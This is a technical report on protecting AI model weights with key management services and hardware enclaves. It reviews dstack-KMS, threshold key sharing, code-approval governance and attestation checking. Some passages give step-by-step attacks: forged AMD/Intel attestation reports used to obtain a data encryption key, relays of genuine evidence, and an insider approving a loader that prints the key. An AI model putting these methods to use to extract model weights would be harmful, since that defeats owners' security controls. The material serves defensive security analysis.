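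The service keeps one secret, called the root key, and calculates every other key from it. Zhou and Yin, in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, an earlier draft, give this example:

SealingKey(epoch) = KDF(RootKey, (deployer_id, app_hash, nonce, "seal", epoch))

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that always gives the same output for the same inputs. An application that restarts on another machine can therefore get the same key again without the KMS having to store it. Changing the epoch, a number for the current time period, gives a new key. Someone who learns one application's key can't work backwards to the root key, but the root key is enough to calculate every key in the system.

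The simpler version of the service starts like this:

1. The first node, a KMS program in its own enclave, generates a random root key.
2. Its attestation document goes into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain whose rules and history anyone can read.
3. The service's operators register each further node in the contract.
4. The first node verifies the new node and sends it a copy of the root key.
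5. When an application starts, it and the KMS check each other's attestation documents while setting up an encrypted connection.
6. The KMS looks up the application's measurement in the contract and, if it is there, derives the application's keys and sends them.

The contract is optional, according to Phala's documentation, so an owner could use dstack-KMS with a private list of approved measurements. Without the contract, outsiders can't see changes to the list.

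The derived keys have different scopes. The disk key depends on both the application and the instance, so two servers running the same application can't read each other's disks. The environment key, which protects an application's settings, depends only on the application. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes how a developer's computer fetches the public key that matches the environment key from the KMS, checks its signature and encrypts the settings before giving them to the host. The host can store the encrypted settings but can't read them.

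A 32-byte DEK would fit easily among those settings. A model owner could encrypt the weights once, pass the DEK in the settings and let every server in the fleet use the same ciphertext. But the DEK would then have existed on the owner's computer, which would break RAND's rule.

If the owner suspects that the root key has leaked, dstack-KMS can replace it. Both keys work while applications re-encrypt their data, and then the service destroys the old one. Replacing the key suits a database that changes every day, because a thief with the old key can't read new entries, but it doesn't protect weights that the thief has already copied.

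### Five copies or three shares out of five

Copying the root key to every node reduces the risk of losing it but makes it easier to steal. With five copies, the service can lose four nodes and recover from the fifth, but an attacker who reads the memory of any one node gets the key. The key's security depends on the enclaves in this version, because every node has the entire root key in memory. Zhou and colleagues say it doesn't, and that they use enclaves only to confirm which program a node runs, but they acknowledge elsewhere that a single compromised node would expose the key.

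Their other version uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can reconstruct it. For a three-of-five split, the secret is the constant term of a quadratic equation, and each node gets one point on the curve. Take the secret 7 and the curve 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*², keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The five shares are:

| Node (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
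|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

Any three points determine a quadratic. The first three nodes' shares give the secret as 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7. Two shares reveal nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits some quadratic through both points. Real systems do the same calculation with a prime much larger than 17.

In general, if *t* of *n* shares are needed, the service survives the loss of *n* − *t* nodes and the compromise of *t* − 1. The two numbers always add up to *n* − 1, so with five nodes the owner has four failures to divide between loss and theft:

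| Arrangement of five nodes | Losses survived | Compromises survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five full copies | 4 | 0 |
| Two of five | 3 | 1 |
| Three of five | 2 | 2 |
| Four of five | 1 | 3 |
| Five of five | 0 | 4 |

If each of five nodes had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, an attacker would have about a 4.9 per cent chance of getting the root key if every node held a full copy. If the attacker had to compromise three of the five, the chance would be about one in 100,000. The assumption of independence is weak, because nodes with the same chip and software have the same flaws, and an attack that works on one may work on all five. An owner who wants the benefit of the threshold should use different hardware and different administrators where possible.

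Nodes can also replace their shares without changing the root key. An attacker who steals one share in January and two more in March can't combine them if the nodes renewed their shares in February. Applications are unaffected because their keys stay the same.

Threshold sharing doesn't protect a key once it reaches the application. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a private key among several nodes, which release their shares only to attested enclaves. Each enclave then reconstructs the whole key. The system protects prompts and answers rather than weights, but every inference enclave would also have to reconstruct a DEK, because it needs the complete key to decrypt the model.

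### What Phala has built

Zhou and colleagues say they have developed both the duplicated and the threshold versions of dstack-KMS. They give no measurements of either, such as how long a key request takes or what happens when nodes fail. To show that the two versions work, they offer only a description of the design and a worked example of how a user would verify an application.

The threshold version appears to be newer. Zhou and Yin's draft says only that the service "can use" threshold key generation, because its calculations are so simple. *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust* describes Phala's earlier KMS as "secured by TEE but not MPC yet", meaning that enclaves protected it but it did not split the key between nodes. It also says that operators had to trigger key rotation by hand.

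The contract rules are part of a commercial service. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* says that the company runs one shared contract on Ethereum and another on Base, and each customer's application has its own contract.

Other parts remain suggestions. Rollback counters are left to the application developer. Zhou and colleagues treat detecting a compromised enclave as largely outside their scope, though they mention running decoy applications with known secrets, or running the same calculation on several machines and comparing the results. A decoy might reveal an attacker who steals from every enclave they can reach, but not one who targets only the weights.

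dstack-KMS has had little outside review. Two zkSecurity consultants spent just under three weeks reviewing dstack in May and June 2025, but the scope they agreed with Phala did not include the KMS. They recommended a separate audit of it after discovering that they had overlooked some of the ways other components interact with it.

### Google's and Microsoft's services for user data

Google runs a similar service that protects data from people's phones rather than model weights. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a long-lived service in an enclave that holds the keys to the uploaded data and controls which other enclaves may process it. According to the project's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the KMS replicates the keys and keeps them only in memory. If the KMS restarts, nobody can read the uploaded data again.

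Google can accept this because it wants statistics from the data, and it can collect more from the same phones later. A lab would find it much harder to accept for weights. If the lab still had a readable copy of the model, it could encrypt that copy again, but the readable copy would be easier to steal than the encrypted one. If it had destroyed the readable copy, a fault that restarted every replica at once would destroy the model.

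For model owners, a more useful feature of Google's design is that the release rules come with the data. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that each device uploads its encrypted data along with the processing steps it allows, and the KMS releases keys only to those steps. If the service follows that rule, Google can't approve a new program for data that a phone has already sent. A model owner could do the same by attaching a fixed list of loaders to the encrypted weights, but would then have to encrypt the model again for every new loader.

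Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* also uses a KMS to protect users' prompts. The KMS generates the key pairs used to encrypt the prompts, replaces them regularly and releases the private keys to confidential GPU machines that satisfy its policy. Before sending a prompt, the user's software can check evidence that the KMS holds the keys.

A separate Microsoft product, the Confidential Consortium Framework, is used to build services that several organisations govern together. Microsoft says it separates governing a service from running its machines. In a key service built on it, a lab's security staff could approve the code while a cloud company replaces broken servers without gaining a say in the rules. This division is as useful for weights as for user data, but someone still has to approve the code.

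### Who may approve new code

Whoever can approve new code for an in-enclave KMS or for the enclaves it serves can usually get the key. Zhou and Yin describe how a dishonest developer could publish a harmless application, wait until people trust it, and then install a version that copies out the private data. The developer could later install another harmless version to remove the evidence. Every version would run in a genuine enclave with a valid attestation document.

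For a model owner, the likely attacker is an employee or somebody using an employee's login. The attacker approves a loader that prints the DEK, starts it once, and then withdraws the approval, much as in the policy-edit attack.

The attack works because an update normally keeps the application's keys. zkSecurity reports that a dstack application gets its identifier from its original configuration, and that later changes don't alter it. The new version can therefore read the old version's data, which a legitimate update needs to do. Zhou and Yin's formula, by contrast, includes a hash of the application's code, so changing the code changes the key. That would prevent a malicious version from reading the old data, but it would also prevent a security patch from reading it until the old version had transferred it.

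dstack's contracts let an owner require several people to approve an update:

1. A developer publishes the new version and sends its hash to the application's contract.
2. The named approvers sign, and the blockchain records each signature.
3. Once enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list.
4. The KMS reads the new list and starts giving the application's keys to the new version.

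Zhou and Yin argue that requiring more signatures can't prevent the secret-update attack, and that changes must also be public. This makes sense in their setting, where users distrust the developer and the developer may choose the signers. It is too pessimistic for a lab worried about one bad employee, because a second person who reads the code could stop the attack. If that person is careless or their login has also been stolen, a public record could still reveal the attack.

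A compulsory delay makes the record more useful. Phala says that changes to its contracts require multiple signatures and a waiting period. With a delay of 48 hours, for example, a lab that noticed an unexpected approval would have two days to cancel it or shut down the KMS. Urgent patches would also take two days, so the owner might want to delay only additions to the list and let removals take effect immediately. The KMS also needs the current list. The host carries its network traffic, so a hostile host might be able to hide a removal by blocking updates from the blockchain.

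Configuration needs the same scrutiny as code. A dstack configuration can include a script that runs before the main application starts, and zkSecurity found that code at this stage could leak secrets when an application used the default KMS. An approver who had checked only the main program could still have approved a configuration that leaked the key. Phala addressed the auditors' findings in a later version.

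A second level of approval applies above the application, where Phala's shared contract identifies the KMS nodes and lists the approved operating system images. Phala says that its cloud service can read a customer's contract but can't change it. Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* says that Lit, which builds on Phala's service, can't change the list of approved code on its own. Neither promise covers the program that holds the root key. Whoever can approve a new KMS program could approve one that joins as a node, receives the root key and copies it out. Zhou and colleagues say that KMS updates need several signatures, so a customer should find out who the signers are and how many work for the same company. A lab with valuable weights could avoid depending on those signers by running the open-source KMS itself with its own contracts, but its own staff would then be the signers.

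An owner could also remove the approvers by fixing the list of permitted code forever, but this has the same drawbacks as a frozen AWS key policy.

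## What reviews of attestation checking have found

Wherever the KMS runs, a verifier has to decide whether an attestation document justifies releasing a key. If it wrongly accepts an attacker's document, the attacker gets the key without having to break the encryption.

### What a verifier has to check

Asad and colleagues point out that a valid signature proves only that genuine hardware produced the document, so the verifier still has to check its contents. The list below combines their checks for AMD processors with those that *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes for NVIDIA GPUs.

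| Check | What the verifier confirms | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | The signature leads back to the chip maker's root certificate | An attacker signs a document of their own |
| Revocation | The maker has not withdrawn the chip's certificate | A stolen chip key still works |
| Firmware version | The chip's firmware meets a minimum version | The enclave runs on firmware with known flaws |
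| Debug mode | Debugging is off | The host reads the enclave's memory |
| Measurements | The image is on the approved list | Any program can get the key, including one that prints it |
| Freshness | The document contains the verifier's current nonce | An old document works again, which matters if its private key has leaked |
| Public key | The key that will receive the DEK belongs to this enclave | The KMS encrypts the DEK to an attacker's key |
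| CPU and GPU together | The GPU that produced the evidence is the one attached to the enclave | The weights go to an unprotected GPU |

Several of these checks are easy to get slightly wrong. Asad and colleagues advise building AMD's root certificate into the verifier, because an attacker on the network could replace one that the verifier downloads each time. AMD packs several firmware version numbers into a single integer, with a layout that varies between chip generations. A verifier that compared the whole integers could miss an older version of one component when another component's version was newer.

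In Schambach and colleagues' system, the GPU signs a report containing a nonce. Software in the enclave's virtual machine checks the certificates and compares the measurements with reference files from NVIDIA. The processor and GPU reports then go to the same key service. Two genuine reports could still come from different machines, because a host could attach an unprotected GPU and forward the nonce to a protected one elsewhere. The enclave's measured code should therefore collect the evidence over the same encrypted session that will carry the weights to the GPU.

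### One request, with and without a check

Consider a lab with an external KMS. A server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU asks for the DEK:

1. The KMS sends a nonce.
2. The enclave makes an ephemeral key pair. AMD's report has room for only 64 bytes of the enclave's own data, so the enclave puts in a hash of the nonce and the public key, and sends the public key separately.
3. The KMS follows the signature to its own copy of AMD's root certificate and finds that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate.
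4. The firmware is recent enough, debug mode is off, and the measurement matches the current loader.
5. The KMS hashes its nonce with the public key it received. The result matches the hash in the report, so the report is new and the key belongs to the enclave.
6. The GPU's evidence also passes.
7. The KMS encrypts the DEK to the public key and sends it.

Without step 5, the host can forward the enclave's genuine report with its own public key. Every other check passes, so the KMS encrypts the DEK to the host's key and the host can decrypt it. The log shows an ordinary release to an approved loader.

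A check can also fail for a reason the owner can't fix. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service built to protect an adapter, a small set of private weights that specialises a public model. The owner verifies an enclave on a rented Intel machine before sending it the key to the adapter. In tests, the check caught altered applications and boot settings before the owner released any secret. However, the cloud platform reported that its firmware was out of date. A strict policy would have refused the machine, so Li and colleagues ran their experiments with a policy that accepted it. A customer can't update a cloud provider's firmware, so the owner has to accept the old version or find another machine.

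### Relaying genuine evidence

In a relay attack, the attacker passes off genuine evidence from one machine as evidence about another. Suppose a lab means to send a DEK to enclave A but has connected to the attacker's machine, B. B opens its own connection to A, forwards the lab's nonce and returns A's evidence. The evidence is authentic and new, so if nothing in it identifies the connection, the lab sends the DEK to B.

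Relaying therefore needs its own defence. *PRA-TLS* (October 2026), a protocol design, treats relaying separately from replay, tampering and forgery, and describes it as a threat to the link between a host's identity and the code it runs.

Attested TLS is a family of protocols that tie attestation evidence to a TLS connection. The enclave can supply its evidence before, during or after the opening handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys. In a 2024 conference proposal, Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, said that Intel's widely used RA-TLS protocol was vulnerable to replay. He favoured supplying evidence during the handshake, which he expected to be secure and fast.

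Two years later, his own group refuted that approach in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). The group used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test four values that could tie the evidence to the connection: the random number that the client sends in TLS, a separate nonce for attestation, a value that TLS derives early in the handshake, and the server's public key. ProVerif found relay attacks on all four values and on the three combinations of them that the group tested.

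An attacker in the middle can copy a nonce from one of its two connections to the other, but it can't do this with the secret that TLS creates separately for each connection. If A's evidence includes a value derived from the secret it shares with B, that value won't match the lab's connection to B, and the lab will refuse. Sardar and colleagues conclude that evidence supplied during the handshake may never be able to identify the keys that will protect the application's data, and they recommend attesting after the handshake instead.

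*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same draft, describes the model's limits in more detail. The model is symbolic, meaning it treats the ciphers as unbreakable and examines only the protocol's design, so it can't find coding errors. It covers connections where the enclave is the TLS server and only the server proves its identity, and it leaves out connections that start from a previously shared key. It also lets the attacker learn the enclave's ephemeral private key.

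The last assumption may explain a disagreement with *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for their own machines. According to *TEE Anchor*, evidence that includes the server's certificate resists relaying, and only protocols that rely on a nonce alone are weak. That is reasonable if the private key never leaves the enclave, because B couldn't complete the handshake without it. If the key leaks, the certificate no longer protects against relaying. Sardar and colleagues give poor random numbers as one possible cause of a leak, and cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

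This result doesn't directly apply to the usual key release, where the enclave is the TLS client and the KMS is the server. A host that relays those messages still gets only ciphertext, unless it has the enclave's private key. Relaying is more dangerous when the owner relies on the connection alone to protect a secret sent over it. An owner who uploads weights to an enclave with its own KMS does this, and a successful relay there would give the attacker the unencrypted model.

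Attesting after the handshake adds delay, and *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a way to reduce it. The client lets its opening message through and checks the evidence while the handshake continues. It holds back its final handshake message and all application data until the evidence passes the check, so a failed check ends the connection before any secrets are exposed.

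Researchers using formal models have also found gaps in the hardware makers' own attestation schemes. Sardar (2024) presented results for Arm's enclave technology in which the evidence kept its integrity but failed the test for authentication, and the evidence about the underlying platform also failed the one for freshness. For Intel TDX, all four properties failed under Intel's own list of trusted components, and three held under a list that the researchers proposed.

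### Published flaws in verifiers and key servers

The relay findings led to security advisories. The table uses CVSS severity scores, which go up to 10. The last column is an inference from what each product does.

| Software | Kind of flaw | Score | Response | Could a key reach an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in enclaves | Relaying | 7.5, and 9.1 for a later report | Moved to attestation after the handshake in version 0.9.0 | Yes, if the owner sends it over the attested connection |
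| Cocos AI | Flaws in its handling of Intel and AMD enclaves | 9.1 each | Published advisories in August 2026 | Probably, if it accepts the wrong evidence |
| Privasys, which makes enclave software | Relaying, and diversion to a different machine | 9.1 | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026 | Yes, over the attested connection |
| Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for running containers in enclaves | Relaying and diversion | 9.1 | Still used the vulnerable method in November 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues | Yes, over the attested connection |
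| Contrast | A flaw in its policies | 9.6 | Published an advisory in August 2026 | Probably, if the policy lets the wrong program run |

Cocos AI's technical response to the relay findings, *TLS and TEEs*, reports the researchers' conclusion that Contrast, Meta's Private Processing, an industry group's sample code and Cocos AI's own product all failed to achieve even the weakest link between evidence and connection. The industry group archived its code in July 2026, and the draft specification behind these designs was withdrawn a day later. Sardar and colleagues say that Meta, like Edgeless, still follows the withdrawn design.

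They also list at least eight advisories for Veraison, an open-source project for building verifiers, including one rated critical, and two medium-severity advisories for a project called weight-custody-manifest. A severity score alone doesn't show whether a flaw could release a key. A bug that crashes a verifier can score highly without releasing any keys, while one that makes the verifier accept bad evidence could affect every key broker that relies on that verifier.

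Sardar and colleagues list 20 entries in the public CVE database and 39 vendor advisories, but some flaws appear in both, and the total includes problems with authorisation, key storage and parsing. The people who found most of the flaws wrote the draft, which the internet standards body has not formally endorsed. The scores of five Privasys advisories also rose from 7.4 in the September version to 9.1 in the November version. The central result is better supported than the count, because ESORICS, an academic security conference, accepted the paper after peer review, and several vendors changed their products.

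A key server can also fail in ways unrelated to attestation. In August 2025, the security company Cyata reported flaws in HashiCorp Vault, a widely used server for keys and passwords. An attacker who can run code on such a server can probably use its keys, and copy any that are not in an HSM, regardless of the result from a verifier in front of it.

### Old enclaves that still pass

The "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack works because a retired image passes every check in the list if its measurement is still approved. The attacker needs only a copy of the old image, which anyone controlling the host could have kept.

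Lists of approved measurements tend to grow. A missing measurement stops a new release from working, so somebody adds it quickly, but an outdated one causes no visible trouble. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise withdrawing access from every retired enclave, not only from those with a known flaw.

Withdrawing a flawed enclave image immediately can reduce capacity. Suppose a lab has 40 enclaves that each restart once a week, and it needs three days to prepare a replacement image. If it withdraws the flawed image at once, about 17 enclaves will fail to restart before the replacement is ready. Waiting for the replacement keeps the service running but gives an attacker three more days to obtain the key. If the flaw exposes the weights, losing some capacity is usually better.

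Asad and colleagues describe a way to avoid listing every measurement on AMD hardware. The owner signs a statement of the expected measurement, and the chip refuses to launch an image that doesn't match. The verifier can then accept any image that the owner's signing key has authorised. Like an AWS policy based on the signing certificate, this approach still accepts old images. However, the signed statement also contains a security version number, and a verifier could require a minimum. Raising the minimum from 6 to 7 would exclude every earlier image, provided the owner had increased the number with each security fix.

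Old firmware creates the same problem. AMD's chips block rollback below a set version, but the host can still run any older version above that floor, so the owner should set its own minimum. After an update, the signed report can show an older version than the one running until AMD makes new certificates available, so raising the minimum too quickly may lock out machines that already have the fix.

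### Tying a measurement to source code

A reproducible build links a measurement to reviewed source code, but only if every build step produces identical bytes each time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the build into compiling the program, assembling a container image and packaging it as an enclave.

Small differences between builds can change the measurement. If two reviewers build the loader at 9:00 and 9:05 and the compiler records the time, they get different measurements from identical source. A compiler that behaves unpredictably or a library without a fixed version has the same effect. Once the builds match, the sev-snp-measure tool can calculate the expected measurement for an AMD machine from the firmware, the kernel and its settings, the initial files and the number of virtual processors. The owner can then approve a value that several people have calculated independently.

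Matching builds don't rule out a compromised build tool, because reviewers who all use the same malicious compiler will get the same malicious image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that one set of enclave build tools was downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered it.

Code that the enclave loads later can also escape review. AMD's launch measurement covers the initial image but not a disk the enclave mounts afterwards or a library it downloads, so a loader that fetches a library at startup could pass attestation and then run unreviewed code. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by using a fixed, read-only image and verifying the actual bytes of the model files the program uses, so that nobody can swap a file after the check.

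If an owner can't make the build reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or using an image that a third party has built and checked. Binary analysis takes expert work for each release, and a third party's assurance can be trusted only as far as its published evidence supports it.

### Who does the checking

The placement of the KMS determines who has to do this work and who has to fix the mistakes.

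| Task | Cloud-native | External | In-enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the verifier | Provider | Owner, or an open-source project | Whoever writes the enclave's code |
| Choosing the approved measurements | Owner | Owner | Whoever approves new code |
| Keeping up with revoked certificates and firmware flaws | Mostly the provider | Owner | The enclave's code, through a host that can withhold updates |
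| Fixing a flaw in the verifier | Provider updates its service | Owner updates its server | Owner builds and approves a new enclave image |
| Reading the verifier's code | Provider and its chosen reviewers | Owner, or anyone if it is open source | Anyone who has the source |

When an in-enclave system is updated, the old enclave has to check its successor before handing over the key. An update that replaces a flawed verifier therefore relies on that same verifier to control who receives the key. If the owner controls any machines and networks, it can reduce this risk by carrying out the update on them.

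With a cloud-native KMS, the owner still chooses the measurements and needs reproducible builds to choose them well. The provider checks the certificates and signatures, where a small error can affect every key. Its verifier also processes requests from many customers and has a permanent security team, so it will have had far more testing than a verifier that one lab wrote for 40 enclaves.

The owner can't inspect the provider's verifier or confirm which version is running. Trail of Bits found no way to bypass the attestation check in AWS KMS, but it examined the service from outside. Veraison's advisories may make open-source verifiers look worse by comparison, although outsiders found the flaws they describe partly because they could read the code. A closed service with few published flaws could be better built, or fewer people could have examined it.

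The provider's verifier is probably the safer choice for a company with no experience of attestation, if the company is willing to trust the provider with the key. If it isn't, it would do better to adopt a maintained open-source verifier than to write one. Where the provider issues signed attestation tokens, as Microsoft and Google do, the company's KMS could require both the provider's token and approval from the company's own verifier. A flaw in one verifier would then not be enough to release the key wrongly, but new enclaves couldn't start if either verifier stopped working.

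## What laboratory attacks on enclave hardware mean for key release

A verifier can perform every check correctly and still release the key to an attacker, because the checks all depend on a signature from the processor. An attacker who copies the signing key out of a genuine chip can forge attestation documents. Researchers have done this with server processors from Intel and AMD, in AMD's case without physical access to the machine.

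### How forged evidence gets a key

Suppose a lab's KMS accepts any AMD server that runs the approved loader. An attacker buys a used server of an accepted model and extracts its signing key. They can then get the DEK like this:

1. The attacker contacts the KMS from an ordinary computer, and the KMS sends a nonce.
2. The attacker makes a key pair and writes a report containing the approved measurement, a recent firmware version, and a hash of the nonce and their own public key.
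3. They sign the report with the stolen key.
4. The KMS follows the signature to AMD's root certificate, compares the contents with its policy and finds nothing wrong.
5. The KMS encrypts the DEK to the attacker's public key and sends it.

The attacker only needs to know the approved loader's measurement and never runs the loader or any enclave. Of the usual checks, only revocation could stop the theft, and only after the chip maker learns which chip's key was extracted.

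A forged attestation report threatens all three placements. A cloud-native or external KMS that accepts the report releases the data encryption key (DEK). With a co-resident KMS, a forged report could lead the owner to upload the entire model to the attacker.

### Attacks through the memory bus

Two of the studies target the connection between a processor and its memory. WireTap, published in 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, tested Intel's SGX, which protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, WireTap extracted a server's attestation key with a passive interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic. The attack requires physical access, and the interposer can be built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The result applies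 to Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4 memory.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory and tested it on 5th-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. Their equipment again cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. On the Intel machine they also modified the operating system's kernel, so a technician with access to the server room but no login probably could not repeat the attack, though the company that runs the server has both kinds of access.

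These attacks work because current server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the traffic directly but can recognise repeated values and match them to a calculation the enclave is known to perform. Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs didn't have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped that protection from the server version when it raised the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

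The researchers obtained the key that certifies the Intel machine's attestation. Both SGX and TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, rely on this key. The machine had Intel's best rating, "UpToDate", so even a KMS that required current firmware would have trusted it. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign reports for programs that had no protection.

TEE.fail used forged TDX attestations to break the guarantees that applications built with dstack got from TDX. It also showed that an attacker can present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This didn't require extracting a GPU's signing key, because an attacker who can forge the processor's report can pair it with genuine evidence from any GPU.

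The AMD result is narrower because it doesn't show that a bus attack can extract AMD's own attestation key. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside an enclave on a Zen 5 processor. These chips have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus. The experiment shows that an application's private keys are at risk on AMD hardware.

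### A software attack on AMD's Milan processors

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD chip derives all its attestation keys. They tested the EPYC 7413, a Milan processor from the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do through the server's remote-management controller. They do not say how much the attack costs, but they have published the source code for the complete attack.

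AMD designed this secret, called the root seed, so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer firmware. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly before it derives a signing key, with more hashes for older versions. Hashing the value for version 10 once more gives the value for version 9. Someone who breaks version 9 can therefore calculate the value for version 8, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 10.

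The first step of the attack uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 but couldn't remove, because it affects code built permanently into the chip. AMD instead raised the firmware version number, so an attacker who loaded the old firmware would get only the old keys. The second step gets around this defence by exploiting missing write protection on the fuses that store the root seed. With the seed, an attacker can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including one that AMD hasn't released.

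Requiring a minimum firmware version is normally a good defence, but it doesn't work against a Milan chip whose seed has leaked, because the attacker can put any version number in the report. An update can't repair such a chip either. The simplest response is to refuse evidence from all Milan processors, since a key from a Milan chip can't produce a valid signature for a newer chip.

AMD replied to the second part of the attack in April 2026. Shen and Qin quote the reply as saying that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This answer is weak because the older flaw was tolerable only while the root seed was safe, and the new attack removes that protection. AMD also issued a security notice about the first step, recommending that server owners reinstall official firmware. That could help an honest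 owner whose server someone had tampered with, but not a model owner whose host is the attacker.

In 2021, researchers extracted seeds from AMD's first three Zen generations by interfering with the chip's voltage, but they needed physical access. The new study matters more for key release because its attack needs only software control of the host, and SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile host with that control.

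### Which processors the results cover

Neither the Intel nor the AMD findings apply to every generation:

| Hardware | What researchers have shown | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Theft of the attestation key with physical access | Nothing further needed for forgery |
| Intel Xeon, 5th generation | Theft of the attestation key with physical access | Nothing further needed for forgery |
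| Intel Xeon, 4th generation, and Xeon 6 | Intel lists both among the platforms the attack extends to | Chuang and colleagues report no key taken from either |
| AMD Milan (Zen 3) | Theft of the root seed by software | Nothing further needed for forgery |
| AMD Zen 4 | The first step of the Milan attack doesn't work | Whether the fuses have the same weakness |
| AMD Zen 5 | Theft of an application's private key with physical access; the first step of the Milan attack doesn't work | Whether the fuses have the same weakness, and whether a bus attack can reach the attestation key |
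| NVIDIA GPUs | Reuse of genuine evidence from another computer | Theft of a GPU's signing key |
| AWS Nitro | None of these studies tested it | Whether similar attacks work |

The AMD entries for Zen 4 and Zen 5 come from Shen and Qin's examination of how each generation authenticates its firmware. The examination rules out their own attack, but an attacker who used another flaw to run code on the chip's security processor might gain access to the fuses.

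AWS's own hardware signs Nitro attestation documents, so a key stolen from an Intel or AMD chip wouldn't help an attacker forge one. Outsiders can't buy a Nitro server to test in a laboratory, so the lack of published attacks doesn't prove that Nitro is stronger.

### Secret Network's shared key

Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its programs in SGX enclaves to keep their data private, is a precedent for giving every enclave the same master key. When a new node joins, the existing nodes check its attestation and send it a secret called the consensus seed, which every node uses to derive the keys to the network's data. Secret Network's technical paper argued that most attacks on enclaves happen in research labs.

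van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK* (2022), a study usually known as SGX.fail, registered a server of their own as a node. Nodes that propose blocks had to put up about $35,100, but an ordinary node only had to pass attestation. The network sent the seed to the researchers' enclave, and they extracted it through a processor flaw that had been public for about two months. Intel still rated the server's Xeon E-2334 processor as trusted because it hadn't yet required the fix.

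The researchers recovered the shared seed from a genuine enclave, along with the server's attestation key. The seed was enough to decrypt the private data of every program on the network, though for ethical reasons they tested it only on their own transactions. They expected the attestation key would also let an attacker run a false node outside any enclave and receive the seed that way, but they didn't try it.

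Secret Network stopped accepting nodes with the flaw, but it couldn't easily change the seed, which had stayed the same since the network launched. Even a new seed wouldn't have protected earlier transactions.

Chuang and colleagues later obtained the network's master key without forging any evidence, by using their interposer to extract a node's private key from its enclave. The same attack would threaten a DEK release, because anyone who extracts the enclave's private key and has a copy of the KMS's response can decrypt the DEK. A TLS connection that ends inside the enclave adds another layer to break, but its keys are in the same memory.

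Intel's slow response in 2022 also shows why requiring current firmware isn't always enough. Van Schaik and colleagues studied six manufacturers and found that the typical one took 52 days after a flaw became public to offer fixes for half its products. The times ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo. The owner of a KMS therefore faces the same choice as with a flawed enclave image, but the loss of capacity could last for weeks. A large cloud provider may be able to patch faster than these figures suggest.

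### What the attacker gets under each placement

The damage depends on whether the attacker forges attestation evidence using their own machine or breaks into one that already holds a key. The table's entries for the cloud-native and external options apply when the owner keeps its long-term keys in an HSM.

| Attack | Cloud-native | External | In-enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging evidence on an outside machine | Fails if the provider accepts evidence only from its own machines | Fails if the owner accepts evidence only from listed chips | Fails if the enclave's code has such a list; otherwise the attacker may receive the key as a new server |
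| Breaking an inference server | Exposes the DEK and the weights on that server | Exposes the DEK and the weights on that server | Exposes the same, plus any other keys held by a co-resident KMS |
| Breaking the KMS's machine | Doesn't expose the KEK through these attacks | Doesn't expose the KEK through these attacks | May expose every key the KMS holds |

A list of approved chips is the most valuable control against forgery because it can prevent the first key release. Each Intel and AMD attestation key belongs to a particular processor. A report signed with a key from a second-hand server would carry that server's identity, and the KMS could refuse it even though the signature and measurements were valid.

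The other controls mostly limit further losses. One release is enough to steal a model's DEK, so a rate limit doesn't protect a lab with only one valuable model, but it is more useful for a KMS that protects many. Suppose a lab has 20 models, each with its own DEK, and its enclaves normally make about six key requests a day in total. Without a limit, an attacker with forged evidence could collect all 20 DEKs in minutes. With a limit of ten releases a day, they could get only about four a day without disrupting normal service, so collecting all 20 would take five days. During that time, the log would show releases for servers that nobody had started.

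The owner could then remove the chip from the list and investigate, and any DEK the attacker hadn't yet requested would be safe. A separate in-enclave KMS can apply the same limits to the requests it receives. But an attacker who reads a key from the KMS's memory makes no request, so no limit applies and no release appears in the log.

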